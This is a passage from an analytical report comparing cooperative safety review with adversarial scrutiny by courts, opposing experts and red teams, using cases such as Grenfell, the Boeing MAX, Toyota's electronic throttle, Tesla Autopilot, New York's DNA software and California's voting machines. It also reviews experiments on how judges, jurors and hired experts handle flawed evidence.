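A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread rapidly up the outside of the building, mainly because the cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, which burns fiercely. The insulation behind the panels was combustible foam. The public inquiry, led by the judge Martin Moore-Bick, found in its 2024 final report that the companies that made and sold these products had been systematically dishonest.

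Arconic, which supplied the panels, knew from its own tests that they performed much worse in a fire when folded into boxes, as they were for Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, issued a certificate in 2008 without those results. The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger and knew that statements in the certificate were misleading.

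Celotex made most of the insulation. For a large-scale fire test in 2014, it added fire-resistant boards to the test wall at critical points. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, left the boards out of its report, so anyone who read it would have believed that the wall had passed without them. The inquiry found that BRE had been complicit in the arrangement.

The inquiry blamed the certifiers as well as the manufacturers. The BBA needed to attract and retain customers, and it was too willing to accommodate them at the expense of the builders and residents who relied on its certificates. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which accredits such certifiers, did little to help because it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it was supposed to check.

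These certificates are a weaker form of review than ONR's. The BBA could refuse a certificate, but it could not stop a company from selling its panels, and a manufacturer that found it too strict could try another certifier. EDF and Areva also paid for their assessment, but they had no other British nuclear regulator to turn to. This suggests that having developers pay for review does less harm than letting them choose the reviewer.

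### Why did the reviewers miss these faults?

HSE found the EPR's weakness in the companies' diagrams and figures. The reviewers of the MAX and the Grenfell materials were not given the crucial facts. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, a reviewer can treat a gap in the evidence as a warning only if they know what should be there. HSE knew from Sizewell B and Olkiluoto what a stronger design looked like. An FAA engineer who believed that MCAS was a small addition to Speed Trim had no reason to ask for a new analysis of it. Outside reviewers of AI developers' reports often know too little to notice what is missing, as that engineer did.

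Reviewers can also examine a narrower question than the one that matters. The MAX descended from an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and American rules let a manufacturer focus on the parts of a design that it has changed and the parts those changes affect. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but badly for their combined effect on the aircraft and its pilots, which nobody had to analyse as a whole. In the Grenfell case, a fire test showed how one particular wall performed, but the people who relied on such tests treated them as evidence about the product in general.

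A narrow question does little harm unless people rely on the answer without knowing its limits. ONR's acceptance of the EPR covered only a generic design, but ONR also published a list of what remained to be shown.

Finally, the two sides may come to want the same result. The international panel heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA. The ministry and its contractors wanted to finish the Nimrod's safety case, and the BBA wanted to keep its customers. ONR also had a reason to want the EPR accepted. It was the first design to receive full acceptance under a process the regulator had set up in 2007, and ONR's chief inspector called this a significant milestone. But HSE had already put its objection in writing, two foreign regulators had publicly agreed with it, and nobody could lawfully build the reactor until ONR was satisfied, so backing down without a real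 change to the design would have been embarrassing.

Four famous cases can't show how often cooperative review fails, because people investigate crashes and fires much more thoroughly than uneventful approvals. The FAA certification process that approved MCAS had also approved many safe aircraft. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, credited that process with a major role in aviation's safety record, an average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years.

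### Are safety cases part of the problem?

The Nimrod aircraft had a British-style safety case and still caught fire. Critics of safety cases argue that this was not a coincidence, while defenders point to conditions in the North Sea before safety cases were introduced there.

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform, killing 167 people. Offshore operators had to follow detailed rules at the time, but did not yet have to produce safety cases. In *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, Paterson (2011) traces those rules to the loss of the Sea Gem drilling rig in 1965, which killed 13. Parliament passed an act in 1971 to allow such rules, but officials took until 1980 to write the full set. The last rules covered well control, and by then several of the largest fields were already producing oil. Paterson argues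 that the industry will always know more than the government and that its technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation. He mainly wanted companies to have to satisfy themselves that their operations were safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find fault. He had found the official inspections of Piper Alpha too superficial to be much use. The government introduced the requirement in 1992.

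It is hard to tell how much good the safety cases themselves did. Before the disaster, the government department that oversaw safety also licensed oil production, which gave it a conflict of interest. Cullen's reforms moved safety oversight to HSE at about the same time as they introduced safety cases. Any later improvement could have come from the new method, the new regulator or both. Paterson considers the approach basically sound, but accepts that evidence from the 2000s casts some doubt on how well it has worked.

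The debate reached the United States after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when American officials came under pressure to adopt the British system. Steinzor (2011) argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea*. Offshore safety cases are strictly confidential, so only the company, the regulator and sometimes workers' representatives can read one in full. The British system also tolerates levels of risk that she considered incompatible with American law. American regulators also lacked the resources to make even a minimal version work.

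Her point about confidentiality is a good objection to the North Sea regime, but not to safety cases in general, since EDF and Areva had to publish much of theirs. Her point about resources is harder to answer. The British regulators charged about £25 million per reactor design just to reach interim approval. JATR found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and an understaffed regulator that receives several hundred pages of argument may do what QinetiQ did. Even Paterson, who defends the British approach, thought there might be good reasons not to copy all of it elsewhere.

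Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Traditional hazard analysis avoids some of this confirmation bias by asking engineers how the system could cause an accident. Leveson also pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work, since most of the literature explained how to write one.

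The Nimrod fits her description well. Its safety case started from the belief that the aircraft was safe and concluded that it was, despite all the open hazards. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them much shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

Detailed rules would not remove the bias. The FAA certified the MAX largely by checking that it complied with regulations. People at Boeing still assumed that pilots would react to a failure as the guidance predicted, but the pilots on the two flights that crashed reacted differently. JATR's chairman concluded that as aircraft become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The EPR's original safety case was also optimistic, but HSE's inspectors had no need to share that view, and they knew enough to ask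 for a better design.

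## When the same system faced both procedures, did they agree?

Inspectors caught the weakness in the EPR and missed the danger of MCAS, but nobody knows what a hostile expert would have concluded about either design at the time. Comparing the two procedures directly requires systems that went through both. Four well-known examples are Toyota's electronic throttle, Tesla's Autopilot, a DNA-matching program in New York and California's voting machines.

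Reviewers cleared the throttle, the DNA program and the voting machines, but opponents or outside testers later reported serious faults in all three. The regulator and the opponents both found fault with Autopilot, but the regulator accepted a software update while a jury awarded $243 million.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In an older car, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota began replacing the cable with sensors, a computer and a small motor in the 2002 Camry. Some drivers later reported that their cars had sped up on their own, and often that the brakes had seemed not to work. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. The company denied that the electronics were at fault and argued that many drivers had pressed the accelerator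 when they meant to brake.

Members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, to investigate Toyota's electronics. NHTSA brought in NASA engineers, who reported their findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). The engineers had much better access than most reviewers get. Toyota let them examine its designs and source code, and NHTSA supplied six cars whose owners had complained.

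The software team worked from April to August 2010 in offices that Toyota or its lawyers controlled, on computers that Toyota provided. According to the NASA appendix on software, the schedule included four meetings a day with Toyota's engineers. The team made more than 100 requests, and engineers in Japan worked on answers overnight. Time was short, so the team concentrated on one model, the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

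The engineers assumed that the electronics had a flaw and tried to find it. They identified two ways the system might, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving an error code. One was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a driver pressing the pedal. A pedal from one complainant's car did contain a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, which had caused a single fault of this kind. But single faults should be much more common than matching pairs, and they should lead to error codes and repairs. Toyota's warranty records did not show this pattern.

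The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that the system's monitoring chip did not detect. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a way this could happen and found none.

NASA's tests did not show that the electronics were a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers described. But NASA warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software has no errors.

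Toyota reported 35 million miles of system-level testing between 2005 and 2010, while drivers reported about one unintended acceleration for every 1.4 billion miles. Even if a software fault had caused every incident, there would have been only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one in 35 million miles of driving.

The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful when the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the results in February 2011. He said that "the verdict is in" and that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The same announcement quoted a NASA engineer, Michael Kirsch, who said only that the team had found no evidence of such a cause.

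In 2010 NHTSA also investigated 58 Camry crashes in which somebody had reported or suspected unintended acceleration, choosing cars that were likely to have usable data recorders. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2012. Its *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that NHTSA set aside six crashes without usable data and 12 that did not look like unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, NHTSA blamed one on a floor mat and 39 on drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The recorders showed no braking in 29 of those 39 crashes, and braking only in about the last second in six more.

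The committee concluded that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation. It also noted a weakness in the software: all the program's tasks shared one large area of memory, which ruled out some automated checks and forced NASA's engineers to inspect code by hand.

#### What the plaintiffs' experts saw

In September 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the case, *Bookout v. Toyota*, went to trial in October 2013. Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialised in software that controls machines.

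Barr's team had about 18 months with the source code in a secure room in Maryland, while NASA had four months. Barr (2013) wrote in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that his team examined more code from more models than NASA did, and tested its theories in real Camrys. It also read the software on the monitoring chip, the system's final safeguard. NASA had never received that code. A Toyota witness confirmed under oath that Toyota, whose supplier wrote the code, had not received it either.

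*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr prepared for the jury, lists several points on which he believed NASA had been misinformed or mistaken.

| | What NASA believed, according to Barr | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of critical data | The software always kept them | It kept none for some data, including the target throttle angle |
| Hardware that detects memory errors in the main processor | Present | Absent |
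| Share of temporary working memory (the "stack") in use at worst | 41% | 94%, before counting some functions that call themselves |
| Software on the monitoring chip | Not provided | Reviewed |

NASA's own report supports parts of this account. It describes the throttle data as protected by multiple copies. It also lists what would have to go wrong for a software fault to escape notice. One item on the list is the memory check finding no error, which suggests that the team thought such a check existed.

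In Barr's theory of the crash, a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the 24 tasks that the Camry's software ran at once. One task, which the experts called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the safety features that were meant to catch faults. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open and those safety features would stop working too. The monitoring chip might cut the power when the driver pressed or released the brake. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, even lightly, the chip would do nothing until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

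Testers confirmed some of these steps by stopping the task deliberately. In one test, a Camry set to 68 mph exceeded 90 mph, and no safety feature intervened for 30 seconds. But nobody had seen the task stop on its own in a car on the road. Barr told the jury he could not identify with complete certainty which bug had caused the crash. He argued that the software routinely erased the evidence, since an engine would run normally after a restart.

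He still considered a software fault more likely than the alternatives. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem with the car, photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, and the car had taken longer to stop than it should have with a closed throttle. The plaintiffs also had skid marks. Their lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that had long criticised NHTSA's handling of the issue, that the marks proved Bookout had been braking. A data recorder might have settled the question, but the one in a 2005 Camry did not store what happened before a crash.

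The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but the company settled within hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), at least nine of the 12 jurors supported the verdict, as Oklahoma law required, whereas a federal court would have required all 12. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, but none of those juries had heard Barr's theory.

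#### What remains disputed

NHTSA kept its position after the verdict. In 2014, the owner of a 2010 Corolla petitioned the agency to investigate sudden surges at low speed, citing Barr's work. NHTSA bought the car and drove it for more than 2,000 miles without reproducing the problem. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) explains why the agency rejected both the petition and Barr's theory.

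NHTSA's simplest objection to Barr's theory was that the Corolla ran different software from the Camry's. But it also argued that the theory was wrong about the Camry. Barr had not identified a specific bug or made one stop the task in normal driving. If the task did stop on the road, some drivers should report that the pedal no longer responded or that the car lost power when they braked, and NHTSA found no sign of either in the complaints it had received or in Toyota's warranty records. Drivers typically complained that the car had surged forward in a car park just as they braked. Barr's theory didn't explain that, or why the brakes would fail at the same moment, and drivers had been making the same complaint for decades about cars with mechanical throttles.

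NHTSA and Barr also disagreed about what happens if Task X stops while the driver is braking. NHTSA reasoned that there would be little danger because the throttle would be stuck at idle, since a driver who is braking has normally let go of the accelerator. In Barr's tests, a car travelled at about 45 mph for more than 30 seconds without responding to the accelerator, and the safety features did not intervene. Both could be right, because the danger depends on how far open the throttle is when the task stops. Barr also argued that corrupted memory could itself cause the throttle to open wider, but NHTSA pointed out that nobody had demonstrated this in a test.

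The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of testing. With 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped, there are more than 16 million combinations, before counting what the car is doing. Barr cited this to explain why nobody had reproduced the fault. NHTSA replied that a theory nobody can test is not scientific evidence. But the same difficulty prevents Toyota from proving that its software can't open the throttle, which is why NASA declined to clear it.

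Some of the plaintiffs' own lawyers had made a similar concession. The Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), NHTSA's rejection of another petition, quotes their April 2013 court filing. In it, they said their software experts had found design problems but had "not been able to identify a defect" responsible for the many incidents drivers reported. The lawyers had some reason to stress how hard the case had been, because they were seeking approval of their fees in a separate lawsuit over the cars' lost value, which Toyota had agreed to settle for $1.6 billion.

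The jury and NHTSA may both have been right, because they answered different questions. The jury had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that a defect has caused or is likely to cause a substantial number of failures, and that these failures pose an unreasonable risk. A bug that caused one crash in a thousand could justify the verdict without showing up in NHTSA's data. The National Academies committee noted that NHTSA does not see it as its job to "prove out" a system by looking for every way it could fail. NHTSA also stated in its 2016 notice that rejecting the petition was not a finding that no defect existed.

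Barr was working for the plaintiffs, and no neutral expert has publicly resolved his disagreement with NHTSA. His evidence weakens the claim that NASA had ruled out a software fault and supports the claim that the safety features had gaps. It is much weaker evidence that software caused most of the incidents, since data from the crash recorders suggest that drivers pressed the wrong pedal.

### Tesla's Autopilot

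Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was safe when drivers used it properly, and that its warnings did enough to keep them attentive.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It came to believe that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall about two million vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. The recall was a software update, sent over the internet, that added more prominent warnings and could suspend a driver's access to Autopilot after repeated inattention.

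When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off.

The opponents who got furthest in court were Dillon Angulo and the family of his girlfriend, Naibel Benavides. In April 2019, the couple were standing beside a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction at the end of the road and hit the parked car. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt. The Tesla's driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

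NHTSA was looking for a pattern across hundreds of crashes, but these plaintiffs could spend years on one. They asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded, and the company said it could not find some of it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla's lawyers said the company had failed to produce the data because of mistakes and denied that it had hidden anything.

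The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

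Other juries had sided with Tesla. In April 2023, a jury in Los Angeles rejected the claim of a driver whose car had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. That October, a jury in Riverside, California, decided by nine votes to three that a manufacturing defect had not caused a fatal crash. Those cases concerned different crashes and alleged faults, so they don't contradict the Miami verdict. But anyone who knew of only one of the three trials could easily misjudge how Autopilot fares in court.

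California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pursued a narrower question. In 2022, it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which suggested that the cars could drive themselves. An administrative judge agreed, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. The DMV only had to compare Tesla's words with what the cars could do, so it did not need to explain any particular crash or show that the software was defective.

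NHTSA and the Miami jury reached similar conclusions on the central question of whether Tesla did enough to prevent misuse of Autopilot. NHTSA's finding was more useful to other drivers because it led to a change in about two million cars. The lawsuit revealed much more about how Tesla handled the evidence from one crash. Neither procedure established how safe Autopilot is overall, which would require comparing its crash rate with that of attentive people driving similar cars on similar roads.

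### New York's DNA-matching program

When several people have touched an object, it can be hard to tell whose DNA is on it. New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyze these DNA mixtures. It calculated how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person had. The laboratory claimed that these figures were reliable enough for a criminal trial.

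The state's Commission on Forensic Science approved FST in 2010 on the advice of a panel of DNA experts. The panel relied largely on the laboratory's validation studies, in which it had run the program on samples from known people. This was a sensible way to test the method. But the laboratory changed the program after it came into use in 2011 and did not submit the new version for approval, because it considered the change minor.

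For years, defence lawyers could question the laboratory's witnesses but could not read the code. In 2016, a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show it to the defence in a case about illegal gun possession. The defence's expert, computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes left out part of the DNA data when calculating a result. The laboratory's published descriptions of its method did not mention this. Adams concluded that there was serious reason to doubt whether the software behaved correctly.

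The prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence from that case, so the judge did not have to decide whether the program was reliable. The laboratory insisted that the change had little effect on its results and that FST was sound. It had already decided to replace the program with a commercial one, for reasons it said were unrelated to the criticism. In 2020, New York's highest court ruled in another case that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the method. The ruling concerned the judge's handling of the evidence and did not establish that any particular result was wrong.

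Adams's discovery weakened a process claim more than the claim of accuracy. The laboratory had falsely implied that it was using the program the commission had approved. Finding out whether the change ever made an innocent person look guilty would require rerunning old cases with and without it. As with MCAS, the reviewers approved one version of the system, and the developer then put another into use.

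### California's voting machines

By 2007, voters in much of California were using electronic machines made by companies such as Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The companies claimed their systems were secure and accurate enough for public elections. Laboratories approved under a national scheme had tested the systems against federal standards, and California had then certified them. The manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, and the public usually could not see the test reports. This arrangement resembled the one behind the Grenfell certificates more than it resembled ONR's.

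California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a new study, the Top-to-Bottom Review. Computer scientists assembled by the University of California received the machines, their manuals and their source code. Some read the code, while red teams tried to break into the systems and change votes.

In only a few weeks, the red teams and code reviewers found serious weaknesses in all three companies' systems. The red teams got past both physical and electronic protections. The code reviewers found basic errors in how the systems protected votes and passwords, and concluded that in some cases an attacker with access to one machine might spread malicious software to others. They also warned that they had probably missed other faults for lack of time.

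In August 2007, Bowen withdrew the state's approval and then restored it with conditions. Counties had to tighten security and audit the results, and most could use Diebold's and Sequoia's touchscreen machines only in small numbers, mainly to give disabled voters access. The state therefore accepted only a narrower version of the claim that the machines were fit for elections.

The manufacturers and many county officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because a real attacker would not usually have the source code or unlimited time alone with a machine, and would have to get past seals, locks and poll workers. The researchers replied that code can leak and that an attacker might work for the election office. Both arguments have merit. The review showed that the machines themselves provided little protection against a capable attacker. It did not measure how well a county's other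 precautions would have worked, and it did not find that anyone had changed the result of an election.

The federal laboratories may have been careful by their own standards. They mostly checked whether a machine met a list of requirements and counted votes correctly in ordinary use. A machine can do both and still be easy to attack, because an attacker looks for whatever the requirements left out.

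### Why did the second look find more?

The opponents' hostility may not fully explain the difference, because NASA's engineers also began by assuming that Toyota's electronics were flawed. The scientists who tested California's voting machines worked for the state and had nothing obvious to gain from a bad result. Both groups searched aggressively without being opponents in the way a plaintiff or defendant is, and in California that was enough to find the weaknesses.

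Access to code and data made a clearer difference. Barr read the monitoring chip's code, which NASA had not read. Adams read FST's code, which the commission had not relied on, and the plaintiffs in Miami recovered data that Tesla had failed to produce. In California, the state gave its testers source code and permission to attack the machines. A cooperative reviewer could have used the same material in each case.

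Hostility may still matter because it helps people get that access. The medical examiner's laboratory resisted releasing its code until a defendant's lawyers persuaded a judge to order it. The plaintiffs in Miami kept looking for the crash data after Tesla said it could not find it, because their case might depend on the data. A reviewer who gets the same answer from a developer may move on to the next question. NASA got answers to more than 100 requests, but Barr's account suggests that some were wrong and that the team had no opportunity to discover this.

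Extra time probably helped Barr, whose team had the code for more than four times as long as NASA's. Extra time can't explain the voting machine results, since California's testers took only weeks to find serious problems in systems that had been through years of certification.

In all four cases, the second group also asked a different question. NHTSA investigated whether a defect was causing crashes across Toyota's fleet, while Barr investigated what could have caused one crash. New York's commission examined whether FST gave good results on test samples, and Adams examined whether the code did what the laboratory had described. The voting laboratories tested ordinary use, and California's red teams tested deliberate attack. Tesla's regulator asked how to reduce future misuse, and the Miami jury asked who should pay for a past crash.

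Access, time and the question all changed together, so four cases can't show how much each contributed. The California review comes closest to isolating the effect of hostility. It suggests that a reviewer with the source code and instructions to break the system can find a great deal without a lawsuit. A fairer test of the two procedures would give a cooperative team and an opposing team the same material, deadline and question, and compare their findings.

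### How typical are these cases?

These four cases are well known partly because the second examination found something surprising. When an expert spends months attacking a system and finds nothing, the lawyers usually drop the case or settle it, and few people hear about it. Anyone judging from the famous cases would therefore overestimate how often reviewers are wrong.

Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 systems, 20 of which have a serious fault. Opponents later examine 100 of the approved systems, including ten of the faulty ones. They find the fault in eight of those ten and persuade people that three sound systems are faulty. The public hears of 11 disagreements, and the opponents were right in eight of them, or 73%. The reviewers were still right about 98% of the systems they approved, but someone who heard only about the disagreements could conclude that reviewers are usually wrong. These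 numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones because there is no record of the attacks that failed.

Court verdicts are also a biased sample because lawyers take cases they think they can win and companies settle many of those they expect to lose. Barr wrote that about 500 injury cases against Toyota were pending when the *Bookout* trial ended. An earlier case was due to be the first tried in federal court, but Toyota settled it for an undisclosed sum. A single verdict is weak evidence of how the rest would have turned out.

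People also tend to forget accusations that investigators later reject. In the 1980s, American owners of the Audi 5000 reported sudden acceleration about 20 times as often as other drivers, and a 1986 television programme called the car "out of control". According to the National Academies committee, government investigators took the car's systems apart and found no combination of faults that could make the engine surge and the brakes fail at the same moment without leaving a trace. They concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The car may still have contributed, because its pedals were in an unfamiliar position and a faulty part sometimes made the engine race, which could have startled drivers into making the mistake.

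## How reliable are courts and opposing experts as judges of safety?

The jurors in *Bookout v. Toyota* had to decide whether a corrupted bit of memory could make a car speed up, and nobody expected them to know anything about software. American courts try to make up for this by having the judge screen expert witnesses and letting each side call its own and cross-examine the other's. In experiments, these safeguards caught fewer flaws than the courts assume. Lawsuits have driven a safe drug off the market, and they have also revealed what a company knew about a dangerous drug. British courts convicted hundreds of innocent people on evidence from faulty accounting software.

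### Which experts does a jury hear?

The main American test for expert evidence comes from a dispute about Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness. The families of two boys with serious birth defects, Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and no study had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies.

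Since the 1920s, many judges had admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether the science was reliable and relevant. It suggested asking whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, how often the method gives a wrong answer, and whether the field accepts it. An appeals court then applied the new test and excluded the experts for the families suing Merrell Dow, which ended their case. Later rulings extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers.

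A judge who doubts an expert can exclude the testimony or let the jury decide how much weight it deserves. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury when the judge should have settled them first. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 therefore wrote the standard of proof into the rule.

Suppose a patient's statistician estimates the dosing system's error rate from 40 prescriptions that the patient's lawyers picked. Before the amendment, a judge might have said that the jury should consider the sample size. Now it is clearer that the judge must exclude the estimate unless the patient shows that it more likely than not rests on sufficient data and a reliable method.

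The same rule applies to the company's experts, but the patient has more to lose from it, because she bears the burden of proof and probably can't meet it without an expert.

### Can judges, lawyers and jurors spot a flawed study?

The Supreme Court assumed in *Daubert* that judges could tell good science from bad. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing this assumption and describes the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

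In one experiment, judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify in a sexual harassment case about a study she had carried out. Some read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version with a basic flaw, such as the lack of a control group. The flaws made no difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony. Of the lawyers who read the same materials, 95% said they would try to have the testimony excluded, and they were as likely to do so when the study was sound as when it was flawed.

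Jurors may notice the most obvious flaws. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) tested 223 members of the public eligible for jury service. They rated a study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result.

Suppose the dosing company reports few dangerous doses on the wards that use its system but gives no figures for other wards. A juror might well ask how those wards compare. The same juror could easily miss that the wards with the system had also hired an extra pharmacist, or that the people counting dangerous doses knew which ones the system had recommended.

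Cross-examination, which is meant to expose such problems, only sometimes did so in these experiments. A well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a control group was missing, but not that a test was unreliable or measured the wrong thing. Lawyers also have to find a flaw before they can ask about it, and the lawyers in Kovera's study rarely planned questions about the most serious flaws.

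### Does an opposing expert help?

In an experiment published in 2008, Kovera and her colleague Lora Levett tested whether a second expert would help jurors. Jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some read no reply, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in some versions explained what was wrong with the research methods.

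The second expert made the jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony. They became more likely to convict whether the defence's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the prosecution's expert had discussed the methods. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) found the same general scepticism in further experiments.

General scepticism doesn't make jurors more accurate. Suppose they hear 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones, with these made-up results:

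| | One expert | A second expert makes jurors doubt everyone | A second expert helps jurors spot flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound studies they believe | 70 | 40 | 65 |
| Flawed studies they believe | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 | 65 |

Doubting every expert reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other by the same amount. It also hurts whichever side depends more on its expert. In the dosing case, that is probably the patient, so the company may benefit from calling an expert who merely confuses the jury.

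Other experiments were more encouraging. Kovera found that an opposing expert helped jurors when the expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws in a study and why its conclusions didn't follow. In another mock trial, 155 participants heard invalid testimony about hair found at a crime scene. An expert for the defence persuaded more of them to acquit, while instructions from the judge had no effect. But no participants heard valid testimony, so the experiment couldn't show whether the expert would have turned them against that too.

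All these volunteers knew that nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their decision. Many read a short transcript, whereas real jurors may listen to experts for days and then discuss the evidence with each other. Most of the experiments also involved psychological research, so jurors could do better or worse with software. Still, the experiments give little reason to assume that a jury will recognize a bad safety test just because each side has an expert.

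### Do experts favour the side that hires them?

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for what looked like an ordinary consulting job. The experts received training in two standard methods of assessing how dangerous an offender is. Three weeks later, each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes and then scored files on sex offenders for $100 each. The lawyer told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. There was no real case, and everyone scored the same three main files. Only four experts guessed the truth.

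One of the methods was a psychopathy checklist scored from 0 to 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher than the defence's in 29% of pairs. Normal variation should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time.

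The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The bias was smaller with the other method, which relies more on facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. An expert who counts a dosing system's errors presumably has less room for bias than one who judges whether its overall risk is acceptable.

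Researchers had already found a similar gap in real cases. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* (Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues, 2012) cites a study in which the state's experts scored the same offenders more than 0.83 standard deviations higher than the defence's experts did. But lawyers in real cases can choose experts who already agree with them, so that study couldn't show that being hired had changed anyone's opinion. In Murrie's experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides at random.

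The effect doesn't always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them they were working for the defence, the victim's side or the court. All three groups rated the child's statement about equally credible, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than those working for the victim. Half the participants had to compare the possible explanations systematically in a table, but this did not significantly reduce the bias.

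If opposing experts are equally biased, a jury that splits the difference might come close to the right answer. This doesn't work if only one side can afford an expert.

### What if the expert is a machine?

Courts also have to decide how to treat the output of AI systems. Suppose the dosing company uses a second AI system to check 50,000 old prescriptions and offers the resulting error rate as evidence. Rule 702 applies if a statistician relies on this figure in testimony, but it's unclear whether the rule applies if the company only calls the technician who ran the check, who may know nothing about the second system's reliability.

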